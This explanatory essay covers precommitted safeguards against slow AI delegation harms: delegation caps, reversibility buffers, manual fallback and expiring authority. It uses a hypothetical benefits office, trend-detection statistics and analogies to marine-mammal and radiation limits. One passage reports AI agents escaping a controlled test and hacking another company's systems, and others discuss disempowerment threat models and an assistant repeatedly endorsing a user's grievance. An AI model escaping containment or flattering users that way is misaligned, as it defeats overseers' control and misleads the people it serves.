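# Safeguards set in advance against AI harms too slow to notice: delegation limits, reversibility, manual fallback and expiring authority

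## Slow harms from delegation to AI and the idea of acting in advance

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that people used to handle. It usually happens in small steps, many of them sensible. Since 2024, several writers have argued that these steps can still add up to slow harm, which is damage that builds up in increments too small, or over too long a time, for those affected to notice before it is hard to undo. Most safety rules respond to an accident, a complaint or a failed test, and slow harm may produce none of these until late. One family of safeguards therefore relies on precommitment, which means fixing a future response now so that it does not depend on a new decision later.

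A hypothetical office decides claims for disability benefits. In the first year it buys an AI system that summarizes medical files, and caseworkers check each summary against the file. The summaries are good. By the third year the system also drafts the decisions, the backlog is gone, and the office has stopped replacing people who retire. In the fifth year the system starts approving easy claims on its own, which new caseworkers used to learn on. By the eighth year an officer still signs every refusal, but most officers have never decided a claim from a blank form, and they sign what they are given. In the tenth year a court asks why refusals for back injuries have doubled, and nobody in the office can explain it. The staff also can't process claims by hand while the system is off, and the manuals describe rules that changed six years ago.

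The bad decision is hard to identify. The manager who stopped hiring had a shrinking backlog and a budget to meet. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, warns that people may come to delegate tasks whose results they can no longer judge. It also warns that apprenticeship could suffer, because organizations are most likely to start by delegating the tasks that train newcomers. Switching the system off would not restore the office's lost skills. *AI Debris* (2026), which examines what failed AI systems leave behind, uses the term "capability debris" for the human judgment and expertise that an organization loses by adopting AI. Managers often expect those abilities to return once the system is gone, but they may find too few skilled staff and little confidence among those who remain.

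### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But people also steer them without trying, because these systems need human labor and thought to run. They call this unintended influence implicit alignment, and think it is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

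In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. So people supply much of what the economy runs on and buy much of what it makes. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to educate them and keep them cooperative. It also needs police and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Countries funded by oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of a state funded by taxes on AI profits. Rentier states are probably their best evidence, because they are real cases of governments being less accountable to citizens they need less.

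Slow harms from delegation can arise even when no AI system is hostile or badly made and every system does what its owner specified. Firms adopt AI because their rivals do, and governments adopt it because it is cheaper or because other governments have it. People and firms may also stop paying for training in work they expect AI to take over, so human skills decline before the automation arrives. The paper calls this anticipatory disinvestment.

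Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with relying on a healthy institution to rescue a failing one. If wages collapse, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but this would move the burden onto the state. Citizens living on state payments would have lost their economic leverage over the government, and the government would have gained some over them.

The loss could also look like success, because in the milder version of the scenario people stay rich, or get richer, while their share of the decisions shrinks. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Real wages may not follow that curve, but if they did, anyone watching wages for a warning would see them rise until quite late.

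The paper's argument ends in existential catastrophe, here meaning the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Many further steps lie between a benefits office that cannot explain its refusals and that outcome, and the support for them is mostly reasoning about incentives. The case for acting in advance does not depend on those steps, because such an office is already failing the people who apply to it.

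Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a takeover by a system far more capable than people. An accumulative risk builds through smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Her example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and job loss. A cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Already fragile markets crash, people who no longer trust what they hear riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate.

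Kasirzadeh's story includes a blackout that makes everybody notice the harm, but too late. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never include such an obvious event, so people hoping to notice it in time can't count on one.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply the idea to everyday use. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and would pass a content check. But over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same account of the quarrel, and other readings become harder to consider. Social media feeds raised the same problem, since every post can be permissible while the feed as a whole keeps a user's view narrow. Li and colleagues call the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use "trajectory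 neglect". It happens because safety work focuses on vivid catastrophes and single outputs.

They use the comparison to identify mechanisms to look for, not to prove that repeated use of AI does damage. Direct evidence of accumulative harm from chatbots is limited. One study they cite, a four-week randomized trial of chatbot use, found no significant effect of the conditions it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but the amount of use was not randomized, so heavy use may be a symptom rather than a cause.

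### Four reasons not to wait

Thin evidence would normally be a reason to wait for more. With slow harm, waiting has particular costs.

People judge the present against the recent past, so their baseline shifts. In the office's eighth year, staff compare it with the seventh, when hardly anyone decided claims from scratch either.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why proof of slow harm comes late. Gradual change has no striking moment, it has many possible explanations, and measuring it requires choosing an outcome and a starting point well beforehand. When refusals of back injury claims double, the cause might be the AI system, a change in the law or a different mix of claimants. The office kept no comparison group that would let it distinguish between these causes.

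By the time there is proof that an AI system is causing harm, the people who must act have come to depend on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause civilizational catastrophe, points out that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off and still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. For example, the head of a benefits office could order its system shut down at any time, but claimants would then go unpaid.

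The ability to respond also decays. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from safety engineering that treats an organization as a set of controls keeping a process within safe bounds. Such controls often weaken well before anything fails. Years without accidents make people complacent, and their understanding of the process goes out of date as it changes. Barrett and colleagues take this pattern from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, so its application to AI rests on analogy. It does fit the office, where people stopped checking because the results in the early years were good.

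Acting early has drawbacks too. If the office keeps ten caseworkers it doesn't need, it wastes ten salaries, and claimants may wait longer for their money. Li and colleagues want stronger evidence for more restrictive safeguards, and they suggest testing reversible ones in the meantime. That standard is fair, and it favors measures an institution can easily drop if the worry proves unfounded. Keeping some caseworkers looks like such a measure, but letting them all go would be hard to reverse if training replacements takes years.

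### Four safeguards

A delegation limit is a cap, set in advance, on the total amount of work or authority that may be handed to AI in a given area. To be enforceable, it needs a tripwire, a measured threshold, also set in advance, that obliges a named body to take a stated action when it is crossed. The office might have ruled in its first year that caseworkers must decide at least a fifth of all claims unaided, and that if the share drops lower, the ministry freezes further automation until the share recovers. This addresses the shifting baseline because the threshold stays fixed while people's sense of what is normal drifts. The limit also reduces the problem of late proof, because the office can count delegated claims long before it can demonstrate harm. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits and metrics of this general kind, though they expect firms to look for ways around them.

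Reversibility concerns whether an institution can take a task back in practice, whatever its formal right to do so. The reversibility buffer puts a number on it:

*reversibility buffer = time the institution can endure without the system − time it needs to restore human operation*

Suppose claimants can manage for six weeks without new decisions. In its second year the office could return to working by hand in two weeks, so its buffer is four weeks. By the tenth year it would have to recruit and train a new staff, which might take 78 weeks, so the buffer would be minus 72 weeks even though the office's legal right to switch off the system had not changed. A duty to keep the buffer above zero deals with the problem of dependence, because claimants could then always manage until the office had replaced the system.

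Manual fallback is the people, skills, tools and records needed to do a task without the automated system. Maintaining it guards against decay in the human ability to do the task. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a public agency can adopt AI and keep its human capacity, provided it treats that capacity as part of the system it maintains. In practice, the agency would budget for caseworkers who decide real claims, and would keep a record of the occasions when human judgment corrected the machine. Fallback overlaps with reversibility, because trained staff do the most to shorten the time needed to restore human operation. But an office might keep excellent caseworkers and still be unable to restore human operation quickly, because it has far too few of them for its volume of claims.

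Expiring authority works through a sunset clause, which ends a power or permission on a set date unless it is renewed. Re-authorization is the decision to renew after review. Expiry mainly helps with late proof, because the office must make the case for keeping its system when the permission expires, whereas under an open-ended permission a critic must show that the system does harm. Expiry does much less about dependence, because an office that cannot function without its system will ask for renewal whatever the review finds, and will probably get it.

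### Would people let it happen?

All of this assumes that society drifts, an assumption Jedlička (2026) rejects in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Taking the work of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues as the leading examples, Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely. They leave out balancing feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows it. Jedlička attributes this to technological determinism, because the scenarios treat technology as the thing that acts and people as onlookers.

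On this view, the first thing they omit is interpretation. People respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its books were sound. Beliefs about AI can likewise change the course of events before AI has done what people fear.

People displaced by technology then organize against it. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s broke threshing machines. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in recent hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood writers' contract fight over AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than weavers were. Jedlička can imagine a conflict between an "AI-loyalist" bloc, whose living depends on the technology, and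 a movement of people it has displaced.

The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently that a uniform worldwide slide looks unlikely. People who feel they are losing a freedom often push back to restore it, while others grow attached to AI companions and may come to defend them. Several futures are therefore possible. Jedlička calls the most dramatic one a "social singularity", a break in which merely anticipating very advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect its development.

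The charge that the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback is overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and revolution, and argue that AI weakens each of them. A strike has less force when the employer can use AI workers instead, and a state with good enough surveillance can stop unrest before it starts. Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag with local recoveries. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance comes early enough, and with enough force, to matter.

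Jedlička concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest erupts, and that some risks become clear only once they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels. The direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Even a successful uprising in the office's tenth year would not bring back its caseworkers.

Events in 2026 provide a partial test. That summer OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a rival AI developer, over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. The Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which closed on September 20, found that 69% of respondents had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. It also found that 55% thought slowing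 down would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

Jedlička has the stronger argument here, because people do interpret and react. They also disagree, as Jedlička would expect. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that the public would slow AI development but not stop it. But these reactions amount to a social singularity only if they redirect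 AI, and by late September the calls for federal action had produced little.

Alarm about sudden danger does not clearly show that people notice slow loss. Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives is more relevant. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March, up from 44% a year earlier. In September the figure was 53%, so it had risen before the season of frightening news and changed little during it.

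Many people were already worried about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June, up from 37% in 2021, and 71% expected it to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades. But these worries are broad, and someone anxious about layoffs may not have noticed anyone losing a skill.

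*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a survey from May, reports that 39% of people who use chatbots and similar tools say they are growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves. About half say they feel lazy or take easy shortcuts at least some of the time. These users think they are noticing a slow loss in themselves, though nobody tested them for it. Worry on this scale has not stopped adoption. The share of adults using such tools in a given week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes the public as deeply skeptical, yet it reports that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Those who feel dependent may not be the ones using AI more, and many users also say it has helped them learn.

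If people half-notice the harm and carry on, dependence explains more of the problem than it first seems to, and the shifting baseline explains less. A warning would not be enough for someone who already knows about the harm but finds the tool too useful to stop using. This strengthens the case for making commitments early.

People fairly consistently want humans to stay involved when AI is used. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) finds that Americans are open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis so long as a human reviews the work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% wanted both human and AI input on medical scans, even when told that AI could read them better than people. A politician could build on this resistance to full delegation. But human review did not catch the problem at the benefits office, where an officer signed every refusal, even in the years when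 no officer could have said whether the refusal was right. Independent standards for AI developers would not have caught it either, because the office's system could have met every one of them.

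## How long a slow decline goes undetected

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named the shifting baseline in 1995, in a one-page essay titled *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Pauly argued that fisheries scientists tend to treat the stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural state, and measure losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work the stocks are smaller, and this becomes the new baseline. Each generation sees a modest decline over its working life, and nobody adds the declines up. Targets for rebuilding a stock are then too low, because they are based on stocks that were already depleted.

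The evidence was anecdotal, as the title indicates. The grandfather of one of Pauly's colleagues fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and used to complain that bluefin tuna got tangled in the nets. Bluefin later almost disappeared from those waters. Pauly objected that fisheries science had no way to use such reports, whereas astronomers use centuries-old sightings of comets and sunspots.

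Anecdotes can't show how fast a baseline moves. Later work on the weather suggests that it can move much faster than one generation replaces another, so even an office with a stable staff would not have decades before its sense of normal drifted very far.

### A normal that is a few years old

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter posts to estimate how quickly people stop finding unusual temperatures remarkable. They identified weather posts by keyword among 2.18 billion posts sent from known locations in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted them by county and week. They then compared each week's temperature with the same county's average for that week in 1981–1990. At a given time of year, some places had warmed much since the 1980s, while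 others had hardly changed or had cooled. This variation let them test whether an unusually cold week drew less comment in places that had already had several.

Unusual cold drew extra posts at first, but no extra posts after it had recurred for more than five years. People seemed to base their sense of normal weather on the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. Comment on humid heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

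To test whether people had stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted to it, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People still felt the discomfort after they stopped commenting on it, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a slow change has become harmless.

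The study measures posts, and people can notice a cold week without posting about it. Because it has less than three years of posts, it compares places with different temperature histories instead of following the same people as their expectations change. It also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think floods or wildfires may be harder to get used to. The result applies to a workplace only by analogy, but if staff at the benefits office adjusted at a similar speed, they would judge the eighth year mainly against the fourth to sixth, when the AI system was already drafting the decisions.

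People may notice records and thresholds more than averages. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analyzed 1,605 survey responses and found that people in areas with more record heat days rated daytime heat in 2022 as worse, compared with earlier years. The effect was small, with each extra record day moving the answer by less than 0.01 points on a five-point scale. Record days had no clear effect on belief in climate change.

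The way data is presented can affect how serious a slow change seems. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 participants 80 years of winters in a fictional town. Half saw a graph of average temperatures, and the other half saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The underlying trends were equally strong. Participants who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. The gap persisted when the researchers added a trendline to the temperature graph, and it appeared again with real lake data.

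Part of the reason is an illusion of abrupt change. In a second experiment, 73% of people who saw the freeze graph thought the pattern had changed abruptly at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph, although the data in both graphs changed gradually. People who perceived an abrupt change also rated the impact higher.

This gives some support to yes-or-no measures of delegation. A minister will probably be more alarmed to learn that the office couldn't have cleared last week's claims by hand than that an average skill score has slipped from 81 to 79. But turning a score into a yes or no discards information, so confirming the trend will usually take more years of data. The illusion of a sudden break could also lead people to look for a cause in the year it seemed to happen. And the participants were looking at a finished graph of 80 winters, which is only possible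 if someone started keeping records long before anyone was worried.

### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose the office did keep records. Each year from the start, the ministry gives a sample of caseworkers some blank claims and scores how well they decide them unaided. The office can then compare each year's score with the first year's instead of relying on memory. But scores vary from year to year, and a slow decline is hard to distinguish from that variation.

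Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, worked out how many surveys it takes. The paper is about counting animals, but the method applies to anything measured at regular intervals. For small rates of change, a good approximation is:

r²n³ ≥ 12 × CV² × (z_α/2 + z_β)²

- r is the change per interval, as a fraction (0.02 for 2% a year).
- n is the number of surveys.
- CV, the coefficient of variation, is the noise: the standard deviation of an estimate divided by its mean.
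- α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, meaning that the test shows a trend when there is none.
- β is the accepted chance of a miss, meaning that a real trend goes undetected. Power is 1 − β.
- z_α/2 and z_β are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2 and β. The first uses half of α because the test looks for change in both directions.

The formula comes from fitting a straight line through the surveys and testing whether its slope differs from zero. With noise CV, the variance of the fitted slope is roughly 12 × CV²/n³. The n is cubed because each new survey both adds a data point and lengthens the period covered, and a longer period makes the slope estimate much more precise. To keep false positives and false negatives within bounds, the true slope r must be at least z_α/2 + z_β times the standard error of the fitted slope. Squaring both sides and rearranging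 gives the formula.

For a decline of 2% a year, noise of 10%, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. So n³ must be at least 12 × 0.01 × 7.85 / 0.0004, or about 2,355, and n at least 13.3. The ministry therefore needs 14 annual surveys, which span 13 years. By the last survey, 23% of the original skill is gone, since 0.98 to the thirteenth power is 0.77. Even then, the test has about a one in five chance of missing the decline.

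If the noise doubles to 20%, the ministry needs 22 surveys, and the loss reaches 35%. The same formula gives the other rows here:

| Yearly decline | Noise (CV) | Annual surveys needed | Lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 9 | 15% |
| 2% | 10% | 14 | 23% |
| 2% | 20% | 22 | 35% |
| 1% | 10% | 22 | 19% |
| 5% | 10% | 8 | 30% |

A slower decline takes longer to detect, but less has been lost by the time the test detects it. Halving the rate of decline from 2% to 1% delays detection by eight years but reduces the loss from 23% to 19%. A very slow decline is therefore one of the easier cases for people with good records, though probably the hardest for people relying on memory.

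The ministry could also accept weaker proof. If it looked only for declines and tolerated a false alarm one time in five, it would need 10 surveys instead of 14, but the loss would still reach 17% before it was detected. Testing less often would save money but delay detection. In Gerrodette's example of California sea otters increasing by 5% a year, counting them every third year cuts the number of surveys from eight to four, but detection takes nine years instead of seven, and the population has by then grown 55% instead of 41%.

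These numbers are minimums, as Gerrodette warned. After two statisticians objected that the method overstated power, Gerrodette agreed in *Models for Power of Detecting Trends* (1991) that short series need a stricter calculation when the noise must be estimated from the same few points. With five yearly flights over the otters and a population growing by 10% a year, the stricter calculation lowers the chance of detecting the growth from 0.72 to about 0.42. In the 14-survey example, it adds about one survey.

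Noise that carries over from one reading to the next delays detection more than independent noise does, because a run of bad months looks like a trend. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, showed that it multiplies the time needed to detect a trend by about [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3), where φ is the correlation between one reading and the next. In one of their cases, a trend of 5% per decade in monthly data with 10% noise takes 16.3 years to detect if the readings are independent and 23.4 years if φ is 0.5.

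Sudden jumps in the record, such as those caused by replacing a station's instrument, can add another 50% or more to the time needed to detect a decline. An office that changes its AI system or its claim rules every couple of years would have such jumps throughout its data.

### Protecting before proving

*The Uses of Statistical Power in Conservation Biology* (Taylor and Gerrodette, 1993) applies this arithmetic first to the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in the upper Gulf of California and drowns in fishing nets. Surveyors see few vaquitas, so their estimates are imprecise. Under common survey methods, the relative error rises with the inverse square root of abundance, so it doubles when the population falls to a quarter of its size. For the range of population sizes that scientists thought plausible, the chance of detecting a decline was unacceptably low. If protection had depended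 on a statistically significant decline, surveys would probably not have detected one in time.

The second case was the northern spotted owl, which lives in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. An earlier analysis had found no significant decline and concluded that the population was stable. Taylor and Gerrodette calculated that if the owls had been declining by 4% a year, a rate that halves a population in 17 years, that analysis would have had at most a 64% chance of detecting it, and probably only about 13%. Its failure to find a significant decline was therefore almost no evidence that the population was stable.

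They concluded that protecting a rare species should not depend on first detecting a decline. US regulators later used this reasoning to limit how many marine mammals fishing fleets may kill by accident.

By custom, researchers hold the chance of a false alarm to 5% and often don't calculate the chance of missing a real decline. That custom makes sense when a false alarm does serious harm and a miss is easy to correct later. For an endangered porpoise, a miss is the more serious error. The same would be true for the benefits office if retraining a caseworker takes years, but that depends on facts about the office that can't be worked out from statistics.

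Protections adopted early also have to be maintained. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026), a statement by a campaign group, about 10 vaquitas remain, down from nearly 600 in 1997. Mexico never fully implemented the protections it adopted in 2020, and in October 2026, when the decline was no longer in doubt, it cut the area closed to gillnets by about 86%. Mexico's president said the change would help fishing communities, according to Reuters' *Mexico shrinks protected area as world’s rarest porpoise battles extinction* (2026).

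### The case for monitoring first

Many people who accept that AI may do slow harm would still rather watch for it and adjust. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities in several countries, sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. It reserves safeguards before deployment mainly for dangers that are urgent, widespread and hard to reverse. For widespread effects that build up gradually and leave a fairly long time to intervene, it recommends long-term monitoring and timely adjustment. Governments would track effects across occupations and groups of people, then change training, teaching or support for job transitions as findings come in.

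This approach avoids needless safeguards and copes better with evasion, which fixed rules invite. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI rules based on risk categories push companies to design around the categories, so that harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz wants regulators to treat every rule as an experiment, watch its effects and revise it. For example, if the ministry required caseworkers to decide a fifth of all claims unaided, the office could hand them the easiest fifth. A regulator who was still watching the rule's effects could respond by changing it.

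Better monitoring than one noisy test a year can also detect a decline much sooner. If the ministry quadruples its independent sample of caseworkers, sampling noise halves, and the wait in the example drops from 14 surveys to nine. A comparison group can reveal a large effect even faster, without a decade of data. The World Internet Conference report cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Those who had practiced with an AI tutor that could give direct answers, and then lost access to it, scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used one.

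Noise is mostly a problem when measuring harms such as declining judgment or unfair refusals. A delegation limit relies on a count of delegated claims, which noise hardly affects.

The monitoring view is weakest on what counts as "timely". The World Internet Conference report sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences, so it leaves open how much evidence should trigger an adjustment. It also warns that deeper integration of AI into critical systems may shorten the time for intervening, so a risk could become too urgent for the monitoring category while the data are still coming in. Paz lists delay and irreversibility among the basic features of harm from AI, and both make it harder to learn by revising.

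Monitoring first is enough when the noise is low, the decline is slow and recovery is quick. Low noise matters most because, under the formula, doubling the noise increases the loss at detection more than doubling the rate of decline does. When the decline is slow, less is lost in each year spent gathering evidence and arguing over it. Quick recovery makes a late discovery tolerable, so the ministry could accept finding out in the fourteenth year if caseworkers could relearn their job in a month.

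At the benefits office, though, recovery takes two weeks in the second year and 78 weeks in the tenth. With skill declining by 2% a year and 2% noise in the test results, annual tests would probably have exposed the decline in the fifth year, when skill had fallen by about 8% and many of the staff still had experience of deciding claims on their own. With 10% noise, ten years of testing would have had only about a 45% chance of detecting the decline.

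## Limits on how much may be delegated

A delegation limit works without anyone having to detect a decline, but somebody has to design it. Under one such rule, caseworkers at the benefits office must decide at least a fifth of all claims unaided, so at most four fifths may be delegated. This rule counts claims, though the ministry could have chosen hours of work or types of decision. The ministry must also settle whether a caseworker who has read an AI summary still counts as unaided. The cap includes no margin for uncertainty, so the office may delegate the full four fifths even if its count is poor. If the ministry runs several offices, it must decide whether the cap applies to each office or to their combined total.

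Regulators have dealt with all of these choices before. Their limits on the accidental killing of marine mammals and on workers' exposure to radiation have been in force for decades, and both cover harm that is hard to see as it builds up.

### Deaths of marine mammals

US law limits how many marine mammals people may kill in each stock, meaning a population that regulators manage as one unit. Taylor, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals*, set out the formula, which entered the law in 1994. The limit is called potential biological removal, or PBR:

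PBR = N_min × ½R_max × F_r

- N_min is a minimum estimate of the number of animals.
- R_max is the fastest rate at which the stock can grow in a year, after natural deaths.
- F_r is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1.0, which lowers the limit for stocks in trouble.

For a stock with a minimum estimate of 1,000 dolphins, a maximum growth rate of 4% a year and a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 deaths a year, where 0.02 is half the maximum growth rate.

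The ½ comes from the logistic model of population growth. In that model, a population grows fastest per head when it is small and stops growing at K, the largest number its habitat can support. With N animals, growth per head is R_max × (1 − N/K). If people kill a fraction ½R_max of the animals each year, the population settles at half of K, where growth replaces the animals killed. That is also the size at which it adds the most animals each year. A recovery factor of 0.5 halves the fraction killed, and the population settles at three quarters of K.

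To account for uncertainty, regulators set the minimum estimate at roughly the 20th percentile of the survey estimate, which the true population probably exceeds. Suppose the best estimate is 1,280 dolphins. With a coefficient of variation of 0.3, the 20th percentile is about 1,000 and the limit is 10. If the coefficient of variation were 0.6, the 20th percentile would be about 800 and the limit 8. A fishing fleet that wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to support better surveys. If limits applied only after a decline was proven, the fleet would benefit from bad data instead.

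Biologists chose these safety factors by simulating populations in which people killed the full PBR every year, calculated from imprecise surveys. A rule passed if at least 95% of the simulated populations met two criteria. A population that started at its most productive size had to be at or above that size after 20 years, and one that started at 30% of K had to recover to its most productive size within 100 years. The 20th percentile passed for both whales and seals.

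The modelers then added plausible errors to the information, such as a biased count of deaths. The rule still passed with a recovery factor of 0.5. Another set of simulations put the factor at 0.65 for whales and dolphins whose status is unknown, so the value depends on which problems the modelers include. The default for endangered species is 0.1.

This is good evidence that the formula can tolerate the errors its designers thought of, but weaker evidence about errors they missed. A simulation also cannot show whether fishing fleets will obey.

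According to *U.S. Marine Mammal Stock Assessments*, which contains the guidelines for the 1995 assessments, each assessment must estimate both the deaths and the serious injuries that people cause in a year. Someone also has to add these up across fisheries. If the limit is 10 and two fleets kill six animals each, both can truthfully report staying below the limit even though the stock loses 12.

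Deaths are fairly easy to add up, but noise, pollution and lost feeding time may weaken an animal without killing it. *Gauging allowable harm limits to cumulative, sub-lethal effects of human activities*, by Williams, Thomas and colleagues, examines how to set limits for such pressures. Few studies had measured the effect of even one of these pressures on a population, and fewer had measured their combined effects. Loss of skill seems closer to this problem than to counting dolphin deaths. Delegating a claim takes away a little of a caseworker's practice, and how much that matters depends on what else the caseworker has stopped doing.

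### Doses of radiation

People can't feel ionizing radiation at the doses that most exposed workers receive. A cancer it causes appears years later and looks like any other. Employers therefore limit the dose instead of waiting for illness.

Radiation regulators set dose limits in sieverts, a unit of absorbed radiation weighted by the damage it does to the body. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommends limiting workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. Its limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows workers 50 millisieverts every year and has no five-year average.

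Workers wear badges that record their radiation dose. The total counted against the limit includes doses from other employers but not natural background radiation or the worker's own medical scans. The limit applies to each worker separately, so a plant can't offset one worker's excess against a colleague's low reading. Employers must also keep doses as far below the limit as they reasonably can, which discourages them from treating it as an amount to use up.

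The commission assumes that any dose of radiation adds cancer risk in proportion to its size. For adult workers, it estimates the added risk at about 4% per sievert. Someone who received 20 millisieverts every year for 40 years would accumulate 0.8 sieverts and, on this assumption, about 3 percentage points of added risk. The assumption is hard to test below roughly 100 millisieverts because the extra cancers are few compared with those that occur anyway. The benefits office has the same difficulty detecting a small decline in noisy test scores.

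Critics argue that the body repairs the damage from small doses and the assumption makes nuclear power needlessly expensive. The NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the assumption in 2021. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump called it flawed and told the NRC to reconsider it. The agency had until November 2026 to issue final rules.

If there is no threshold, biology can't determine where to put the cap. The 20-millisievert cap is a judgment about how much risk a job may impose. Such judgments can turn out wrong even after decades of use. In 2011 the commission cut its recommended limit for the lens of the eye from 150 to 20 millisieverts a year after studies found cataracts at lower doses than expected.

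As with radiation, nobody has found a threshold for delegation, meaning a share of AI-led work at which an institution's skills suddenly collapse. Delegation also lacks a unit like the sievert. Under the no-threshold assumption, radiation doses are easy to add because each millisievert counts the same. But the last tenth of claims that an office hands over is probably worse than the first tenth, because the office then loses the last people who could train anyone.

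### A worked cap for one office

The following cap for the benefits office is constructed. The numbers are invented, and so is the formula, which borrows the structure of PBR:

*delegation cap = Q_min × r × F*

- Q_min is a low estimate of the number of caseworkers who can decide a claim to standard without AI.
- r is the number of out-of-practice colleagues each of them can retrain within the time claimants can wait, while keeping up with their own claims.
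- F is a safety factor between 0 and 1.

A post is the amount of work one caseworker could do by hand. Suppose the office's claims would take 100 posts. Seventy caseworkers still decide claims themselves, and the AI system does the other 30 posts of work, supervised by staff who used to do that work and are now out of practice.

The ministry gives blank claims to 30 of the 70 caseworkers, and 25 (83%) decide them to standard. The 20th percentile of that estimate is about 78%, which gives a Q_min of 54. The other 16 caseworkers can keep deciding claims as they do now, but the office can't count on them to train anyone.

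Claimants can manage for six weeks without new decisions. Suppose each qualified caseworker can retrain one colleague in that time, so r is 1. With a safety factor of 0.5, the cap is 54 × 1 × 0.5 = 27 posts. The office has handed over 30, so it is three over its limit.

The 0.5 needs its own justification. It would cover a bad month in which retraining goes at two thirds of the expected speed and a quarter of the trainers are ill or have left, because two thirds of three quarters is one half. No one has used simulations to choose a factor for a benefits office, as the biologists did for theirs. A ministry that took the method seriously would simulate resignations, surges in claims and slow training until it found a factor that still worked under those conditions.

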